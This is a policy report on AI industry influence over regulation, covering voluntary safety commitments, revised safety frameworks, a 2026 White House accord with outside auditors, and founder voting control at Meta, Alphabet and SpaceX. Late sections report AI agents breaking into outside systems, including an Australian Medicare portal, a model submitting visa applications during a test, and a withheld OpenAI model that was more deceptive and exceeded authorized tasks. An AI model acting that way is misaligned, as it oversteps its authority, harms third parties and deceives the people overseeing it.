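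The choice of articles had a large effect on these counts. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 collected articles but in only about 2 of the 75 Reuters stories, even though Birhane and colleagues say that EU technology laws are the biggest target of corporate lobbying in the EU. Copyright lawsuits are public and make good stories, but reporters usually don't learn about private meetings. The counts therefore reflect what reporters could see and chose to cover, so they are a poor guide to which tactics companies use most.

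The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of the research, describes corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to act in corporations' interest, but the team counted tactics whether or not any public body gave way. A company can break copyright law, for example, without capturing the people who enforce it. Complaining in public about unfair rules counts as "playing victim", whether or not the rules are in fact unfair. Lobbying includes any communication intended to influence decisions, so the tally can't distinguish a company that asks for a binding constraint from one that fights it. Anthropic's lobbying for California's SB 53 would count in the same way as Meta's lobbying against SB 1047.

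The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before comparing their choices, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. That is a sensible way to improve a list of tactics, but another pair of readers might have reached a total well above or below 249.

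Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of this, writing that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs and that their results cannot show whether the tactics affected regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The news stories can't establish whether it is one. The list is more useful than the counts, because other researchers could apply it to lobbying records or officials' diaries, which are less selective than the news.

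### Who supplies the evidence

Companies may also gain influence by knowing more than their regulators. Dickinson points out that policymakers who recognize their ignorance ask the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a related danger, "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material.

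*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of industry influence in public comments. US federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before deciding. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After excluding near-identical comments from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

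In the table, businesses are set at 1 in every column, so a 2 means twice as many citations as in a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
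| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A business comment of average length cited about four sources, most often websites, while one from a civil society group cited about nine. The figures for trade associations' research articles and for universities' and government bodies' legal sources are not clearly different from 1. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 779 organizations and other commenters in that analysis, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, and 10 of those 38 were businesses.

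Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. If companies were trying to overwhelm agencies with technical studies, public comments are one of the first places it should show up. The result is also consistent with 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted in 2024, only one of which raised any concern about information overload.

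Citation counts measure control of information only indirectly. A developer that describes how its own unreleased model behaved in testing may cite nothing, even though the agency has no other source for that information. Tran and colleagues also count companies separately from the trade associations that often represent them. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests to Tran and colleagues that companies leave the legal argument to the associations. Companies also have other ways to reach officials, including private lobbying and testimony to Congress.

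The researchers could not test whether any of the evidence changed a rule, because many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to one. An agency's references to comments would not prove that the comments changed its rule, either. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of such references came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments mainly to protect their rules in court.

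### Influence that leaves no record

Interviews can reveal some of the influence that happens in private. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees identified agenda-setting, or influencing the problems officials think about and the solutions they consider. They identified direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

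Most of these experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them, an economist, said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits that description quite well, though it also fits Anthropic's stated reasons for endorsing it.

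Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. They said so before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws and before the attempt to freeze state rules, so their opinion is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had also shown them a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some of the answers.

### Safety science as a reason to wait

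Companies can set the agenda by making a policy question technical. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have the most information. Yew and Judge argue that the science of testing AI models can steer governments toward voluntary standards in this way.

Yew and Judge start from the companies' safety frameworks, which promise stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. The promise works only if the tests are reliable, and the companies describe them as rigorous. But when a government considers making rules, the same companies stress how young the science is. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic called this a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and in 2023 OpenAI urged the US government to help the science mature. Companies also pay for some of the research. Yew and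 Judge argue that this research makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, while the need for more of it becomes a reason to delay binding rules.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and they don't measure whether these arguments led any official to change course. The companies' two positions can also be consistent. Suppose a test wrongly flags one in five safe models. A company might sensibly add safeguards whenever a model is flagged, since a false alarm means a few weeks of extra work, while a legislator might hesitate to make every flagged release illegal. The science being new is therefore a good reason not to write a fixed pass mark into a statute, but a poor reason to keep the results from inspectors.

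If a company sincerely objects that the science is immature, its objection should weaken as the tests improve. Anthropic's objection weakened somewhat, judging by its June 2026 proposals, but it weakened less judging by its later draft bill.

Many people who make these arguments probably believe them. A policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that some companies could be "very much on board" with making public health and safety a priority. A think-tank leader agreed that some support for regulation is genuine, but thought that others with more selfish aims could co-opt it. Companies can also promote researchers who already agree with them. Even if everyone involved is sincere, officials will then hear the industry's view more often than they otherwise would.

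Sincerity therefore does not settle whether an industry has captured policy, because a sincere company can be wrong about what the public needs and a cynical one can lobby for a good law. Wei and colleagues observe that some accusations of capture from companies and investors are self-serving. But companies are not the only ones to raise the concern, and Dickinson treats the risk of capture as a reason for caution about new AI rules. Carpenter and Moss are wary of this reasoning, because critics who see capture everywhere often want to abandon regulation without asking how to protect it.

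### A study that could show capture

*The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, explains that researchers can see lobbying but not its influence. To detect that influence, they have to estimate what officials would have done if nobody had lobbied them.

An experiment would be the most convincing way to measure industry influence. Suppose an agency has to revise 200 draft provisions on AI testing. It randomly splits the provisions and its staff into two groups, with 100 provisions in each, and only the first group meets the companies before revising. If the first group softens 35 provisions and the second softens 20, the meetings led to about 15 extra changes. Independent experts who don't know which group made each change then judge whether it harms the public. If they find 12 harmful changes in the first group and 4 in the second, the meetings caused about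 8 harmful changes. Those 8 are evidence of capture, and the other 7 may have been useful corrections. Few agencies would agree to such an experiment, though the pollution regulator in Gujarat did let researchers assign its auditors at random.

Without direct evidence of influence, researchers have to reconstruct what happened from documents and interviews. To show capture in New York's RAISE Act, a researcher would need to know what Governor Hochul's office thought of the ban on risky releases before companies contacted the office, who asked her to remove the ban, and whether people with no stake in the industry also wanted it removed. The researcher would also need good reason to believe that the ban would have served the public.

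Provisions that survived are just as informative. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If companies fought the deadline as hard as they fought the ban, the governor's office was able to refuse at least one of their demands. Moss and Carpenter stress that capture is a matter of degree. An office can give in to companies on one provision and refuse them on another.

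## Checks on whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

A company that offers a promise in place of a law has a stronger case if it kept its earlier promises. The longest record on AI begins in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard their models against theft, and publish what the models could and could not do. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that nobody had specified who would carry out the audits or hold the companies accountable.

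### A scorecard for 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the original text. One commitment concerned model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators for this commitment were whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits access to staff who need it.

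A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the percentages for the five companies whose positions on bills are best documented, and the average for all 16.

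| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 35 |
| Sharing information about risks | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 53 |
| Securing model weights | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 0 | 17 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
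| Public reporting | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 71 | 64 |
| Research on risks to society | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
| Overall | 83 | 80 | 77 | 73 | 67 | 53 |

Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. However, the paper's detailed scores show full marks for one of them, Palantir, which would raise the average from 17% to 23%. The high average for marking AI-made content is inflated, because companies that make no audio or image models received those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

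The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, and its two extra months can hardly explain such a large gap. If they are right, companies earned some of their points for things they would have done anyway. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also needed to do to sell the models.

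### When silence counts as failure

A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies restrict access to their weights but only four say so publicly. The audit would record a success rate of 25% when the true rate was 75%.

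Some companies may have scored zero on commitments that didn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment on model weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one arguably had no obligations under it, but the researchers scored each company's main model regardless.

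The method can also produce scores that are too high. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers also could not check whether employees followed published policies.

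Another check is to ask the companies directly, as Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did in 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Six of the first seven signatories answered. Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting, which largely agrees with the later scores. But companies that answer such questions are assessing themselves. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Both readings were possible because the White House had never defined what would satisfy the commitment.

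A company's silence can still reasonably count against it somewhat. For each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves. Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure will never be enough, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to see the private records and publish their conclusions.

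### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them the level at which risks would be intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. The 2023 commitments contained no comparable promise to stop.

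Publication was easy to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so several signatories had missed the deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the content of all 12 on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. Almost none set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which model abilities would make the company pause development. A company could therefore publish a framework as promised but leave its commitment to pause so vague that nothing would ever trigger it.

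A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published safety information about it several weeks later. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the first version experimental, said it was meeting them. The two sides disagreed partly about when a model counts as released, and no one had the authority to settle the question.

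The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. The panel uses public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which partly make up for what companies don't publish. In the December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The experts grade companies against their own idea of good practice, so a company can get a D without having broken a promise. Still, the companies rank in a similar order in the White House audit.

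### Companies that rewrite their own frameworks

A company can also escape a commitment by changing its text rather than breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

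The provision makes some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience its customers. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. And if every developer adopted the same rule, the most careless one would largely determine the safeguards of the rest. Suppose four companies have safeguards at level 10 and a fifth releases a model at level 4. Each of the four could drop to level 5 and truthfully say it was still more careful than the fifth. In February 2025, Google DeepMind included a related reservation in its own framework, warning that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

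In its original framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran its safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. The new version of the framework separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and most of the demanding ones are now in the second group. Anthropic also set safety targets, which it described as public goals it would grade itself on rather than "hard commitments".

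Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A private company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards without state help, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments. The science of measuring dangerous abilities was also less clear than Anthropic had hoped, and politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

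The first of these reasons, the mutual-restraint argument, may well be correct. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had larger rivals and made the promise anyway. Since then, both the evidence on how hard the safeguards were and the prospect of regulation had changed. A company that had made the promise to forestall a law would probably also withdraw it once a law looked unlikely. Anthropic's later proposals for a law covering every leading developer fit the mutual-restraint explanation better than this one, but the weak draft bill does not.

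The new version did add some oversight by committing Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and having outsiders review some of them. The public may learn more from these reports than it did from the old framework, but they cannot replace a rule about when to stop.

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the protections under its framework. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. It did this as a precaution, because it hadn't established that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon but couldn't rule it out. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard that went with those protections, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model's weights. With a launch approaching, Anthropic had an obvious reason to lower a standard it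 might otherwise have failed to meet.

State law now limits this freedom slightly. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and, within 30 days of any important change, to publish the new version with a justification. The framework is therefore enforceable while it is in effect, but the company can still remove a promise to pause if it explains why.

### The statement against Anthropic

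On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February revision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

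Anthropic has long answered such criticism much as it justified the revision, by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. The argument is hard to test because it would justify staying in the race at almost any level of danger, as long as another developer seemed worse. It also assumes that Anthropic's participation does not speed up the race.

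A thousand signatures show that many people have lost trust in Anthropic, but they add no evidence about its conduct. The signers also disagreed about AI, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development. On both the White House audit and the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic did better than almost every other developer. The critics are holding it to a higher standard, which is fair to the extent that Anthropic asked for trust on the basis of that standard. But a developer that never promised to pause cannot be accused of withdrawing the promise, so other companies may respond to this kind of criticism by promising less.

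### The White House Accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord.

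*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

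The executives publicly welcomed all this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the layers of auditing and the need for public confidence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

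The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Set up an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
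| January 31, 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Companies have until December 31 to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for reporting findings, so a company can comply even if the audit takes two years. The auditor may start work a month before the company has any standards to audit, and the board committee may meet on the day those standards take effect. That meeting is only an aim, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

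Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay it too, since the accord sets up no other source of money. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a company design its safety controls and then audit them, or agree to examine only the parts that work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from strict rules on who may offer them, but the accord does lack these rules.

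Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their financial auditors, so payment by the company does not make an audit worthless. But US law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring those auditors, restricts the other services they can sell to the same client, and puts them under a national board that inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar supervisory body for AI auditors. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and standardize contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Under the accord, each company decides these matters for itself. Wheeler's main objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) is that the companies can decide how much oversight to accept and what it will cover.

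The report goes to the committee of the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no reader outside the company. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a shortened version to the public. If the six companies publish nothing, anyone who later tries to score the accord will have the same problem as Wang and colleagues of guessing whether silence means a company failed to keep its commitment. An earlier agreement is even harder to check. In August 2026 the leading developers and the government agreed on a voluntary framework for advanced models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules were not public and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

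The accord creates no new legal requirements. It has no clear penalties for a missed deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. On the five-part test, it is a voluntary commitment, though it could let outsiders see more than they do now.

A breach might still have consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can sue companies that deceive their customers, so falsely claiming to have passed an audit would be legally risky. The government can also apply pressure without relying on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".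 *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, which a State Department spokesman said prompted the task force's first action. Companies that sell to the government or need its permission to export have good reason to listen. But this pressure depends on which officials are in office and how they feel about the company, so they may pursue a minor breach by a company they dislike while overlooking a serious one by a company they favour.

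The accord allows for the possibility that laws will eventually replace it, and the companies could hardly claim that duties they had already accepted were impossible to meet.

### A release that OpenAI called off

The best recent evidence that an unenforceable promise can restrain a company comes from OpenAI, which had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

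No regulator ordered this. OpenAI set the standards itself, and its leaders could have lowered them or released the model anyway, as the chief executive in the invented example wanted to do. Instead, they gave up a launch in a market where a few weeks matter. The decision is evidence against the view that the company's safety policies have no effect on its products.

How much the decision to withhold the model counts depends on OpenAI's other reasons for making it. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and companies withhold bad products even without a safety policy. The decision also came after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, when another failure would have been especially damaging and new laws seemed more likely. The accord came one day after the report. Under the forestalling explanation, a company would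 be expected to be strict at such a moment. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its product line by perhaps a month.

Outsiders also learn about cancelled releases more easily than about ignored warnings. On September 29, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If both reports are right, OpenAI overrode its safety staff early in the year and deferred to its safety tests in the autumn. It may have learned from the incidents. But a safeguard is less useful if it works only after a public failure, and nothing in OpenAI's standards prevents its leaders from overriding safety staff again.

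### A breach that Australia heard about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to the technology magazine *Information Age*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may have noticed the breach late or needed time to investigate, so the delay does not prove that it hid the breach. By the middle of October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, so it was not keeping such incidents secret in general. But during those months the Australian government did not know of the breach and could not protect its citizens' records or warn anyone, which left OpenAI in control of when the people affected would find out.

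The delay may not even have broken a voluntary commitment. In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would work toward sharing information about risks with governments, but the promise set no deadline and did not specify which governments. The Seoul commitments refer to sharing sensitive information with trusted parties such as a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the United States. State laws probably would not have helped much either. California's 15-day reporting deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and the reports go to California officials.

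The accord's signatories now promise to prevent their models from breaking into other systems. If an agent does it again, the outside auditor may discover the breach, but will report it to a committee of the company's own board. Australia would still depend on the company or the US government to tell it about the breach.

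## How super-voting shares keep founders in control

The White House accord relies on a committee of each company's board to make sure managers fix the problems an auditor finds. Meta and SpaceX each have a founder who can replace the board, and Alphabet has two who can do so together. These founders hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, usually ten each. A founder who keeps these shares and sells ordinary ones to the public can own a small part of a company and still win every shareholder vote.

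### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a company has 1,100 shares. The founder owns 100 with ten votes each, and the public owns 1,000 with one vote each. Each side has 1,000 votes, although the founder owns only about 9.1% of the company. One more share gives the founder a majority. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, has 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*) of the votes.

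| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13.5% | 61% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 81% |

A founder who starts with 30% of the shares could sell more than two thirds of them and keep control. Some founders have 20 votes per share (Fortune, 2026), which lowers the stake needed for control to about 4.8%. Shares with no votes lower it further, because the company can issue any number of them without reducing the founder's share of the votes.

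A founder's voting power can also grow without the founder buying anything, because super-voting shares usually turn into ordinary ones when other holders sell them. Suppose the founder has 60 ten-vote shares, early investors have 40, and the public has 900 ordinary shares. The founder has 600 of the 1,900 votes, or 32%. After the early investors sell, their 40 shares carry one vote each, and the founder has 600 of 1,540 votes, or 39%.

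### Why independent directors need the founder's approval

Stock exchanges call a director independent if the director doesn't work for the company and has no other tie that would compromise their judgement. The founder's votes alone can still be enough to elect such a director.

A founder with most of the votes can reverse a dismissal by the board. Suppose a board of nine, eight of them independent, dismisses the founder as chief executive. If the company lets shareholders act by written consent, the founder can replace all eight the next day by signing a document, and the new directors can then rehire the founder. Staggered terms or a rule that requires a meeting would slow this down. But the independent directors know the founder would probably return anyway, so they have little reason to hold the vote.

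Directors can still demand records, object in writing or resign in public. They also owe the company a duty of loyalty, and a court may support them if the founder tries to take the company's money. But they cannot run the company for long in a way the founder opposes.

Nasdaq, which lists all three companies, normally requires independent directors to hold most of the board's seats, choose or recommend candidates for the board, and set executives' pay. A "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors, may skip these rules and the yearly reviews of its nomination and pay committees, but it must still have an independent audit committee. The exemption can leave fewer people on the board who are inclined to ask awkward questions, though it does not change who wins a vote.

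### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owns 99.8% of the Meta shares that carry ten votes each and has 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sent shareholders before their annual meeting. Its share counts imply that he owns about 13.5% of the company. Funds run by BlackRock, an investment manager, own nearly half as much of Meta as he does but have only 2.8% of the votes.

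Meta is otherwise fairly conventional. Eleven of its 12 directors are independent, as is every member of the committee that handles pay and nominations. One of the 11 is the investor Marc Andreessen, a major donor to the super PAC Leading the Future. Zuckerberg can replace the directors, even though they have the power to dismiss him as chief executive.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that all ten proposals shareholders put to a vote in May 2026 failed. Zuckerberg had about two thirds of the votes present, because owners of a fifth of the ordinary shares did not take part. If he voted against every proposal, subtracting his votes from the total against each one gives the level of support among other shareholders. The table covers seven of the ten proposals and leaves out abstentions.

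| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a yearly vote on executives' pay | 27% | 87% |
| Move away from unequal votes | 26% | 85% |
| Publish results separately for each class of share | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on human rights checks | 4% | 14% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

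Zuckerberg's votes decided the first three. Meta's board defended the unequal votes by saying they let the board and managers focus on the long term, and it described its own oversight as robust and independent.

His votes also seem to have decided who sits on that board. If he backed all 12 candidates, about 55% of the other votes went against John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor. Elkann kept his seat. Even an honest director in that position may know that the other shareholders would have chosen someone else.

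### Alphabet

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together have 52.7% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but own less than 11% of the company, according to a shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's shares carry ten votes, one vote or no vote each.

*Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, puts the founders' share of Alphabet's votes much higher, at 90%. That is probably a mix-up, because the founders own about 90% of the ten-vote shares, and those shares carry only 59% of all votes.

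The difference between 52.7% and 90% matters because neither founder has a majority alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the outcome. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is also not a founder. The board can dismiss him, and Page and Brin, who are both directors, can replace the board if they act together.

Ten shareholder proposals failed at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026. One of them, which asked for an equal vote for every share, won about 31% of all votes but an estimated 96% excluding insiders' votes.

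### SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, would have 82.4% of the votes after the sale, according to the preliminary prospectus the company filed that month, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Published estimates of Musk's holding differ because they count different shares. The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) includes shares he can buy with options and 1.3 billion shares that he will fully own only if SpaceX meets performance and other targets. Excluding both groups of shares, he owns about 40% of the company. He can already vote the 1.3 billion shares, which raises his voting power from about 78% to 82%.

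Musk also has protection that does not depend on a majority of all votes. The owners of the ten-vote shares, called Class B, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would choose five members of a board of nine. They keep that right as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected separately to this right and to the ten votes per share.

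Once all his shares have vested, Musk could sell most of them and still control the board. Other people own roughly 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, he would need only slightly more than that to hold a majority of the class and choose most of the directors. Based on the prospectus's share counts, he would then own less than 4% of SpaceX and hold about 22% of all votes.

At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he has more than 90% of them. Officials at large public pension funds wrote to SpaceX that "as a mathematical matter" he could be fired only if he voted against himself, Fortune (2026) reported.

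SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. He said that boards normally decide whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg if they were willing to lose their seats, and he would have to reverse the decision in public.

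| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders in control | Zuckerberg | Page and Brin together | Musk |
| Share of votes | 60.8% | 52.7% | about 82% |
| Share of the company | about 13.5% | under 11% | 40% to 48%, depending on what counts |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Class B owners, meaning Musk |
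| Shareholder proposals in 2026 | All ten failed | All ten failed | Listed only in June |

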